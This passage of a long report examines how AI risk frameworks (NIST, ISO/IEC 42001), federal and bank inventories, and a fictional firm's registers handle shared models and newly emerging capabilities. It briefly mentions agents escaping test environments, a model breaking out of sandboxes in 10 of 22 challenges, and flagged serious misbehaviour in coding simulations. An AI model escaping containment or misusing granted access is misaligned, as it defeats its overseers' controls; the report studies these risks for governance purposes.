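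NIST limits the profile to risks for which evidence existed when it wrote the text, and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. It is not entirely consistent about this. The first of the twelve areas is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which NIST describes as something that may happen "in the future". It cites studies in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine. For other dangers, a company that uses only the profile is relying on the evidence available in mid-2024, though NIST says that later versions may add risks.

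Only one of the profile's suggested actions, GV-1.3-005, names monoculture. It involves keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, "potentially including" special risk levels for systems to address problems such as monoculture. NIST does not explain how to set these levels, and it acknowledges in an appendix that gaps in measurement make ecosystem risks difficult to estimate precisely. Other actions cover wider harm, such as considering how AI-generated content might affect different social and economic groups, but none of them includes a way for a company to find out how many others depend on the same model.

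The profile is more useful for a model that several systems share within one company. In GV-1.6-003, NIST suggests that inventory entries include the underlying foundation model, its version and how the organisation accesses it. With a column for the model, a reader could distinguish a company that runs Fennick's three systems on one model from a company that runs each on a different model, even if their use-case registers were identical. Other actions cover over-reliance on third-party data. They also cover fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand, and tests of those fallbacks.

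NIST also addresses relations between systems. In action MP-2.2-001, it asks organisations to document which upstream data a system relies on and whether other systems depend on that system. At Fennick, this would show that the coding agent reads the lease notes, where a customer could have hidden an instruction. The action covers dependencies in general, but NIST tags it for information integrity and problems with components, so a company might use it only to trace where its content comes from.

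Some actions concern the model before anyone has chosen a use for it:

- GV-1.2-002 is a policy to evaluate "risk-relevant capabilities" before deployment and afterwards.
- GV-1.3-003 is a test plan for highly capable models, which the developer should write before it starts developing them. The tests are for weapons-related and offensive cyber capabilities.
- GV-1.3-007 is a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.
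- MS-2.7-001 is a security assessment whose list of threats includes "autonomous agents" and the theft or exposure of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

In its test plan, NIST asks "whether the model may misuse" these capabilities, which oddly describes the model itself as the one misusing them. This may be loose drafting, since the profile attributes many risks to human behaviour. A developer could still cite the sentence as grounds for testing what a model does with dangerous abilities when nobody has told it to use them.

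In MP-2.2-002, NIST also suggests observing how a system interacts with external networks, particularly where this could compromise content provenance, the record of where a text or image came from. The action resembles a safeguard against escapes, but its purpose is to protect that record. The public working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, which explains why so many of the actions concern labelling and tracing content and so few concern containing an agent.

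### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open

The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, and its edition gives the standard's own wording on scope and definitions. That wording allows for a risk that belongs to the whole company, since objectives can be organisation-wide as well as specific to a project, product or process. Fennick could start from the objective of taking bookings every working day and ask what might prevent it. It would quickly identify the loss of the shared model, without having to go through each use.

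Clause 6.1 covers risk assessments and impact assessments. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a certified organisation must document a process that assesses the likelihood and impact of AI risks and compares them with its risk criteria and AI objectives. The process must consider consequences for the organisation, individuals and society. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, places this risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 and says that it fills the risk register. The company contrasts it with the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4, which starts from one AI system. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy, says that the impact assessment must include the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse.

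ISMS.online's account of clause 6.1.2 emphasises the organisation's own risks, while the Cloud Security Alliance's includes harm to society. On the Alliance's account, a developer could use the clause for the risk that an agent escapes from a test and damages other people's computers. Even on the narrower account, the developer could list the resulting lawsuits and loss of reputation.

The impact assessment requirement still leaves room for hazards that belong to no single use case, because a company must do the risk assessment as well. In practice, those hazards can still be left out, depending on where the company starts. If Fennick carries out three impact assessments and copies their findings into the register, it ends up with three sets of entries about three systems, but none for the shared model. If it starts from company-wide objectives and adds the impact assessments afterwards,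 the shared model gets its own entry. Fennick could show an auditor a documented process in either case.

A company that combines the NIST and ISO documents could easily slip into the first procedure, describing contexts one system at a time and then estimating likelihoods only for what those descriptions contain. NIST's crosswalk matches Map 1.1, the description of a system's context, to the impact assessment in ISO clause 6.1.4. It matches Map 5.1, the likelihood and size of each impact, to clause 6.1.2 and the guidance on impact assessments. For risks that are difficult to measure (Measure 3.2), the crosswalk lists event logs, monitoring and continual improvement. Logs record what a running system has done, so they provide little evidence about an ability it has never used.

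The companion standards have a similar division of work. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is the British edition of ISO/IEC 42005, and its title identifies the system as the thing to assess. A company looking for company-wide hazards would do better to start with ISO/IEC 23894, which draws on general risk management. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) shows that it has also become a European standard.

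An ISO certificate covers only the scope that the company sets. ISO/IEC defines the "organization" as only the part of a larger entity that is within the scope of the management system. A developer could therefore certify the division that sells its chatbot and leave out the laboratory where it trains and tests new models. Customers would then learn nothing from the certificate about escapes from tests or about what models do inside the laboratory.

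Dhiman is not entirely consistent about what the NIST framework governs. One of his tables lists the handling of risk over an AI system's life, and another lists the AI system in its context of use. NIST's text supports both descriptions, since its Govern function concerns the organisation and its Map function mostly concerns one system. The EU AI Act, the third text in his comparison, governs systems and companies' roles according to intended purpose. Dhiman warns that an organisation-level control does not automatically satisfy a duty that applies to one system.

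Conversely, a complete set of controls for individual systems does not control what those systems share, although Dhiman does not make this point. His method for combining the three instruments begins with a central inventory in which the company classifies each system, so the basic entry is still the individual system. He says that all three instruments only partly address general-purpose and agentic AI. His comparison is conceptual, and he has not tested the method in real organisations.

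### The four tests applied to the texts

To represent a hazard in its risk framework, a company has to name it, record it, estimate its size and assign it an owner. NIST's documents are voluntary, so they permit and recommend practices but don't require any. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for companies that want a certificate, but it avoids specific guidance on how to run processes such as risk management.

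For names, the texts are uneven. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to context, contracts or the law to define what counts as high risk, so a company has to supply many of the names itself. NIST's two documents come closer to some of the four hazards than to others:

| Hazard | Closest wording in NIST's documents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An ability nobody planned for | "Unanticipated, and emergent" risks; tests of "risk-relevant capabilities" | Which abilities to test for, apart from weapons and cyber-attack |
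| An agent that escapes a test environment | Halting development; "autonomous agents" in a list of security threats | The escape itself |
| Many deployments failing together | "Algorithmic monoculture"; "single points of failure" | A way to learn who else uses the model |
| A model that misuses its access | Tests of whether a model "may misuse" dangerous capabilities | Misuse of access that the company granted for ordinary work |

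A company could record any of the four. NIST asks for a way to track emergent risks, and a certified company must document each risk it has identified. If Fennick's assessor writes "all three systems depend on one model" in the risk assessment, the company must keep that entry and treat the risk. But the duty begins only once somebody has identified the risk, and an assessor who looks at one system at a time may never notice that the three share a model.

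The texts help least with estimating the size of a risk. A certified company must assess likelihood and impact, so every entry needs an estimate, but the estimate can be poor. NIST lets organisations document that they cannot measure a risk, and in the profile it asks them to explain why. Barrett and colleagues accepted a similar compromise, seeking guidance whose use an outsider could check even where nobody could yet measure the probability or the consequences. Recording "unknown" is better than inventing a score of 2 out of 5, but Fennick's managing director cannot use it to decide how much to spend.

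Adding up the entries would not help either. In Manage 1.4, NIST defines the remaining risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If each of Fennick's three systems is down for two days a year, the sum is six system-days, whether they fail on the same two days or on six different ones. The profile's inventory of models and versions would at least show that the systems could fail together. To estimate how often, Fennick would also need the supplier's record of faults.

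Ownership of a hazard depends on who controls its cause. NIST makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risks (Govern 2.3) and asks organisations to decide who can switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use (Manage 2.4). At a developer, the same executive could halt training, cut off a test environment and withdraw a model's access to internal systems. Fennick's managing director has no such power over the model. Contracts can give Fennick some influence over the supplier. In the profile, NIST suggests using them to ask for notice of serious incidents and to settle who is responsible when a system changes. When an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part, and they may have no authority over a laboratory outside it.

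## What AI inventories record

US federal agencies have to publish inventories of what they use AI for, which makes these inventories easier for outsiders to study than those of private companies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells agencies what to report and combines their answers into one public inventory. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agencies then had to use inventories that list AI by use to work out which uses depended on that one supplier.

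### The federal form

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines an AI use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, procures or uses AI for its work. Agencies must therefore report AI they are still developing or buying, as well as AI embedded in a larger product.

The form has up to 32 fields for each use case, 23 of which are general. The agency gives the use a name and an identification number, says which bureau it belongs to, and describes the problem it is meant to solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs. It also reports the stage of development, the start date and whether the use involves personal information.

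The other nine fields apply only to deployed uses that are "high-impact". OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum behind the current inventory, uses this term for AI that could have significant impacts when deployed. For these uses, the agency reports whether it tested the AI beforehand, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review, trained the operators and set up a way to appeal. These are good questions for someone whose benefit claim an AI system helped to reject. They are less useful to an official who wants to know what several uses have in common:

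| What the official might need to know | What the form asks for |
|---|---|
| What the AI is for | The problem, the expected benefits and the outputs |
| Who supplied it | The vendor of the system |
| Which model and version it runs on | Nothing |
| Which other uses depend on the same model | Nothing |
| What the system can read or change | Only whether the use involves personal information that the agency holds |
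| How many people use it | Nothing |
| How likely and how severe the harm could be | A description of potential impacts, for deployed high-impact uses |

Some agencies name the model anyway, in one of the free-text fields. A reader can also match entries that list the same vendor or system. Agencies give the system's name in connection with its authorization to operate, the official security approval to run it, so the name might lead to more detailed security records elsewhere in the agency. But if two entries list different vendors whose products run on the same model, nothing on the form connects them.

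### What agencies leave out or merge

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories. The other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, as well as most basic and applied research. They must still report research that aims to develop a particular application for the agency, is already covered by an agreement to move it into the agency's operations, or uses AI in ways that significantly influence decisions about individuals.

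The research exemption spares laboratories a lot of paperwork about experiments that may never affect the public. It also means a federal laboratory could give an AI agent tools, just to find out what the agent can do, without listing the experiment in the inventory. If the agent escaped its test environment, the inventory might have no record of the experiment.

Agencies can also report a common use once, even if many offices share it. OMB lists 20 such uses, including sorting email, summarising long reports, planning travel routes and generating code. It allows this because it considers individual entries for every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI impracticable. High-impact uses still need their own entries.

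Merging makes sense for travel routes but is less suitable for code, because a tool that suggests the end of a line and an agent that can rewrite a live booking system both generate code. OMB's list also includes managing or implementing security controls for information systems, which can require extensive access. If Fennick were a federal agency, it might be able to report its coding system this way, and the inventory would not show that the coding agent reads the customer assistant's lease notes.

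The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* has one file for individual uses and another for consolidated ones. OMB requires agencies only to certify that consolidated uses exist, but some agencies also published the names of the commercial products.

### What the totals can show

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 individual uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classified 445 of these as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the most uses overall, with 447.

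News outlets disagree about how much the total grew. Government Executive reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 after it started including research and development projects that it had previously left out. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in strategy or actual use.

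The high-impact total also depends on agencies' judgement. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow. Including all 110 uses would have raised the total to 555.

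The inventory totals are a poor guide to dependence on one supplier. Government Executive counted 102 uses with a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Claude. Those 25 mentions are about 0.7% of the 3,611 entries, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the government's AI work depended on Claude, because an entry counts once whether ten people or ten thousand rely on it. HHS had given all of its staff access to Claude in December 2025. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

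The Copilot figure has a different problem, since Copilot is a product name and does not identify the underlying model. Dependence is also hard to track over time because some agencies do not maintain the identification numbers that OMB requires. When such an agency renames a use, readers may be unable to tell whether it is new.

The inventory gives the minimum number of agencies that would have something to check if a supplier's models failed. If ten agencies name that supplier, the minimum is ten. Estimating how likely their systems are to fail together requires information about the models themselves.

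### The order to remove Anthropic

The dispute began when the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop limits on the military's use of its models. Anthropic refused because it wanted safeguards against their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump told all agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies that already relied on it six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from its AI testing platform and its main contract schedule.

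Reporters soon searched the inventories for uses that the order would affect. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a review of 20 agencies' inventories found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic at least once. FedScoop called this almost certainly an undercount, and its examples show how much depended on what each agency had chosen to write:

- NASA named both the model and its version, Claude Sonnet 3.5, for two chatbots.
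- The Department of Veterans Affairs attributed a cybersecurity use to a company called Andesite AI. Its entry also mentioned that Andesite's product used Claude Sonnet through Amazon's cloud service, which the form did not require.
- The Treasury did not mention Claude at all, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic products to write code.

The Treasury may have reported this work in a merged entry for code generation, which OMB's rules would allow. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had named only its direct supplier, a search for "Anthropic" or "Claude" would have missed that use too.

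Agencies could begin carrying out the order without a complete inventory. HHS first switched off its department-wide access to Claude, which ended the uses that relied on that access. It then told its divisions' chief information officers to start contingency planning for other technologies that Anthropic supports, focused on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives". So HHS was still tracing some of its dependence on Claude after the order arrived. The Treasury's spokesman could say how many engineers were affected despite the gap in its inventory, presumably because the department had other records, such as user accounts or licences.

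The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, changed models while its use stayed the same. Thousands of employees use it to summarise, draft and translate documents. After the order against Anthropic, the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the chatbot's information then went only as far as May 2024, according to an internal document reported by TechRadar. StateChat also relies on technology from the data company Palantir. An inventory entry that named Palantir as the vendor and described the three tasks could have remained correct without any edits, even though only the earlier version of StateChat was exposed to the order.

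The immediate disruption seems to have been modest. The Treasury said its engineers had moved to other products easily. The Office of Personnel Management was still in the early stages of introducing Claude, and the State Department had designed StateChat to work with several models. These cases are evidence that an incomplete inventory does not always cause serious trouble. But the agencies had up to six months to switch, and they would have less time if a shared model suddenly developed a dangerous fault.

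The order did not stay in force everywhere. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of a federal court in California paused it with a preliminary injunction, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to their previous status. In late August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the proper process for its supply chain designation.

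The Pentagon had also used another legal rule, and a different court heard that part of the case. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude Anthropic's products from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. After the ruling, the part of the removal that could go ahead was in the Defense Department, which does not submit an inventory.

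The two courts also disagreed about a hazard that belongs to no single use. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing some national security functions. Lin found that the government's other dealings with Anthropic were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Whoever is right, a supplier that changed its model could affect many uses at once, but the federal form records the vendor separately for each use and has no field for the model.

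### Private companies

The order also affected government contractors. The law firm Taft warned in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* that defence contractors might have to certify that they do not use Claude in work for the Pentagon. A contractor can check its own Anthropic account in minutes, but to certify honestly it may also have to ask its software suppliers which models their products contain. Contractors complained in Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026) that unclear rules about Anthropic's products were leaving "traps" for them.

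Private companies seldom publish their AI inventories, so there is much less evidence about what these contain. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI’s Emerging Vendor Risks* that employees often adopt AI tools informally, which makes it hard for companies to identify, replace or audit them. A better inventory form would not solve this problem, because if Fennick's sales team used a chatbot without telling anyone, it would be missing from a list of models as well as from a list of uses. Fennick would have to check its network traffic, expense claims and software licences to find the chatbot.

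### Banks' model inventories

Banks have kept inventories of their models for years, mainly statistical models that estimate things like credit losses. From 2011, the main US guidance was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve.

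The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes a model inventory as common industry practice. An effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand and manage model risk "at the individual and aggregate levels". Aggregate risk includes dependencies among models, shared data or assumptions, and anything else that could impair several models at once.

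A bank might feed one model's unemployment forecast into two others that estimate losses on mortgages and credit cards. If the forecast is too optimistic, the bank will underestimate both kinds of loss. An inventory that records which models depend on the forecast lets the bank find and correct both estimates. If the bank has only separate risk lists for mortgages and credit cards, it may treat the two errors as unrelated.

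The guidance measures a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much a bank's decisions depend on the model's output. When a bank extends a model to a new use, the regulators suggest further analysis and a review of the existing controls. So a bank can have one entry for each model and still assess each use in its own context, as people who think risk depends on context would want.

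The guidance is not enforceable and does not prescribe a list of fields. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. More importantly, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank used Fennick's language model for contracts, customers and code, the guidance on model inventories would therefore not cover that model. The regulators still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

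The OCC's framework for examiners, which followed in November, does cover generative and agentic AI, but starts from what a bank uses the AI for. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that examiners should adjust their work to the importance of each use case. The OCC says the framework may help trace how AI risk passes between risk categories, but that this does not imply a requirement to aggregate AI risk.

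This division is awkward for shared models. A traditional credit model often has one main purpose, so an inventory of such models looks much like an inventory of uses. A language model can serve dozens of purposes in the same bank, which makes a separate entry for the model more valuable. However, the guidance that recommends model inventories excludes language models, though a bank may still add them. The Federal Reserve Board must follow OMB's rules for its own AI, and the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists individual and consolidated uses separately.

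## Capabilities that appear after a use has been approved

Before Fennick approved its contract summariser, its lawyers tested the tool on old contracts. They learned how well the model summarises contracts, but not whether it can write malicious software. The supplier might also replace the model the day after approval. Either way, the model behind an approved use may be able to do something that nobody at Fennick has considered.

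### Three meanings of "emergent"

People call such abilities "emergent", but the word has more than one meaning. In research on language models, it usually means an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that researchers could not have predicted from the smaller models' results. This unpredictability matters most to developers, who want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it.

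A model can also have an ability from the start that nobody looked for. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise selective testing for missing risks of this kind. Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't let it work for long enough. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has an example from ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. When two of OpenAI's models produced similar amounts of text, the newer GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But with much more text, the older model solved 30.3% of the challenges, compared with 22.1% for the newer one.

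A supplier can also add abilities after a use has been approved, through an update or new tools. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A supplier can therefore make a model more capable without training a larger one. In late September OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on its existing GPT-6 Astra model but have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI tested how the agents behaved during long sequences of tasks, but for their cybersecurity abilities it referred readers to its earlier tests of the model.

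### The dispute over sudden abilities

The research meaning of "emergent" comes mainly from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of sudden improvement. In one, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce an answer with L digits and gets each digit right with probability p. If errors are independent, then:

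probability of a fully correct answer = p^L

If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%, assuming errors are independent. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore shows a sudden leap, while a test that gives partial credit shows steady progress. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Schaeffer and colleagues identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two strict scoring methods. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps were impossible.

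Later work supports parts of both positions. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that models stayed near chance on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. That year, Snell and colleagues found that they could sometimes predict a jump in a larger model's performance by giving smaller models extra training on the task, but only if the larger model was trained with no more than about four times as much computing power. So developers can foresee some abilities a short way ahead if they already have a test for them.

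Partial-credit scoring is useful for forecasting, but strict scoring, which counts only complete successes, better reflects the harm to a victim of a cyber-attack. An attack that fails at its last step does not breach the system, so a small improvement at each step can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

### A new model under an old name

Suppose Fennick's supplier sells its model under the name Tern. In March, Fennick tests the summariser on 200 old contracts, finds that it misses a liability clause in 6 of them, and approves it. In September, the supplier replaces the model but keeps the name. Fennick repeats the test and finds only 2 missed clauses. Unlike the old model, the new one can also find unknown security flaws in software and write attacks that use them.

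| Field | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarising contracts | Same |
| Department and users | Legal | Same |
| Data the system can read | Contract archive | Same |
| Supplier's product | Tern, current version | Same words, different model |
| Likelihood of a missed liability clause | 2 | 1 |
| Severity | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 8 | 4 |
| Control | A lawyer reads the full contract before signature | Same |
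| Ability to attack software | No field | No field |

The score halves just as the model becomes more dangerous, even though Fennick's assessor has made no mistake. Even if Fennick recorded exact version numbers, the table would show that the model had changed but not what it could now do.

For the summariser alone, the lower score is reasonable. The system can read contracts and return text, so an assessor who added "cyber-attack" to its entry would exaggerate the risk of summarising contracts. But Fennick's coding system uses the same model and can run programs. A thief who stole Fennick's access key to the model would also not be limited to summaries. OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and products, into something harmful. The assessor could put some of this under "writing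 code", but would have no entry for a thief who uses the model for their own purposes.

Suppliers do reuse model names. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product, Codex, kept the July version. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on the update, distinguishes the two versions only by month. A company that used both products could write "GPT-5.6 Sol" in two entries that refer to different models.

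In ChatGPT, the August version replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. The August version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult questions, but the score in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses in trials with real users. OpenAI also gave the August version the same ratings for dangerous capabilities as the July one, so this case shows the problem with names but not a new dangerous capability.

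### OpenAI's finding about Astra

A month later, OpenAI released a model that did have one. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause severe harm and rates them, with Critical above High. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them.
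- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level for cyber capability. OpenAI reported that it could find flaws and pieces of attacks, but could not complete an attack on a well-protected target by itself. On 7 August, after testing its next model, Astra, for a few days, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later.

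Astra's most impressive score was 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score is weak evidence of Astra's capabilities because OpenAI suspects that it had been trained on some of those flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published flaw from memory. On a newer test with flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra's success rate was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol.

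The expert-led tests are more convincing. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The specialists then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to take it over within 12 hours.

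Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI therefore had to judge from a small number of targets whether Astra could break into "many" well-protected systems.

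Later evidence supports its decision, particularly on the condition about complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could mount new attacks on a hardened corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 tests, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

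Irregular's tests of long attacks suggest that an earlier model already had some of Astra's ability, although these results look like a jump from nothing to near-perfection. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% on Irregular's tests, and Astra reached 59%. The tests differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. OpenAI had also been watching for this ability under a framework that dates from 2023. It knew what kind of ability might appear, but not which model would have it. Wisakanto and colleagues would call this a "known unknown".

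### What a customer's record would have shown

Suppose OpenAI were Fennick's supplier and Fennick had approved its coding system with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The inventory entry would name that model, and the register would list insecure code with a score of 10. Neither would include OpenAI's High rating, because Fennick's forms have no field for it. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August would not have changed either record, and no change was needed, because customers could not yet use Astra.

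If Fennick then moved the coding system to Astra in September, someone would change the model's name in the inventory, but the purpose, data, owner and controls could stay the same. If Astra wrote safer code, the risk score might even fall. The word "Critical" would appear only if an employee read OpenAI's report and decided to add it.

Fennick would not get every capability that OpenAI's specialists saw in their laboratory. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber-attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds further safeguards, so Fennick could reasonably consider its version less dangerous than the laboratory version.

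The safeguards create a smaller hazard that fits Fennick's register. OpenAI warns that its monitoring may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When a company's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. Fennick could enter "coding task stops halfway" under "writing code", count how often it happens and make the head of software responsible for it.

The same entry could hide a weaker control. Suppose Fennick runs its coding agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. OpenAI tested its models on 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses for such barriers, and reports that Astra broke through in 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind this software, but a company with a single layer would be less safe after the upgrade, even though its register would still correctly list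 a sandbox.

A cautious Fennick might have stayed with the cheaper Sol models to avoid the Critical rating. This would have worked in September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High. OpenAI updated that model, again without changing its name, and published a report on the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as an efficient model for everyday work, but OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An inventory that listed only "Sol" would have stayed accurate all autumn without showing the update, the new model or its Critical rating.

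### Whether reassessment solves the problem

Companies already have two procedures that would help Fennick here. Under change management, they review a change before it takes effect, and under periodic reassessment, they review each use again at fixed intervals. Fennick could ask its supplier for advance notice of new models and, where the supplier allows it, keep the old version until the new one passes Fennick's tests.

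Fixed review intervals do not suit the pace of model releases. OpenAI released or updated models or agents on at least six occasions between 6 August and 17 November 2026, and an annual review could have missed all of them. A review triggered by each new version is better but depends on the supplier announcing the change. It also would not be triggered when someone discovers an ability in a model that Fennick already uses, because the version has not changed.

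Even when a review is done promptly, it usually covers only the approved task. Fennick reassessed the summariser properly by repeating its test of 200 contracts, and found it safer than before. To discover the new ability, Fennick would have had to test the model for something the summariser never does.

Few customers could run such a test, because OpenAI's required specialists, a secure laboratory and days of work by many agents at once. Outside testers can also get access that customers do not have. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes the non-profit's tests of whether that model would help people misuse biology. SecureBio received several variants of the model three weeks before release, including one with its biological safeguards removed that OpenAI never released.

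SecureBio found that an early variant, with only the outer layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the customer version would have missed the problem.

Fennick therefore has to rely largely on what the developer publishes. From Astra's system card it could learn the Critical rating, the evidence behind it, how Astra compares with earlier models, and that Astra is better behaved in some respects. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fennick would have to weigh Astra's greater ability against its lower tendency to misuse that ability, and the card has no figure for how likely harm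 is in a company like Fennick.

OpenAI withholds the names of the products that Astra attacked and publishes only a summary of its safeguards report. This is sensible because the details could help attackers, but it means customers cannot check some of the company's conclusions. OpenAI also changed the card after publication, adding on 9 September that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published on launch day, lacks that caveat. A customer who read only the overview, or who read the card before the change and did not return to it, would have missed the caveat.

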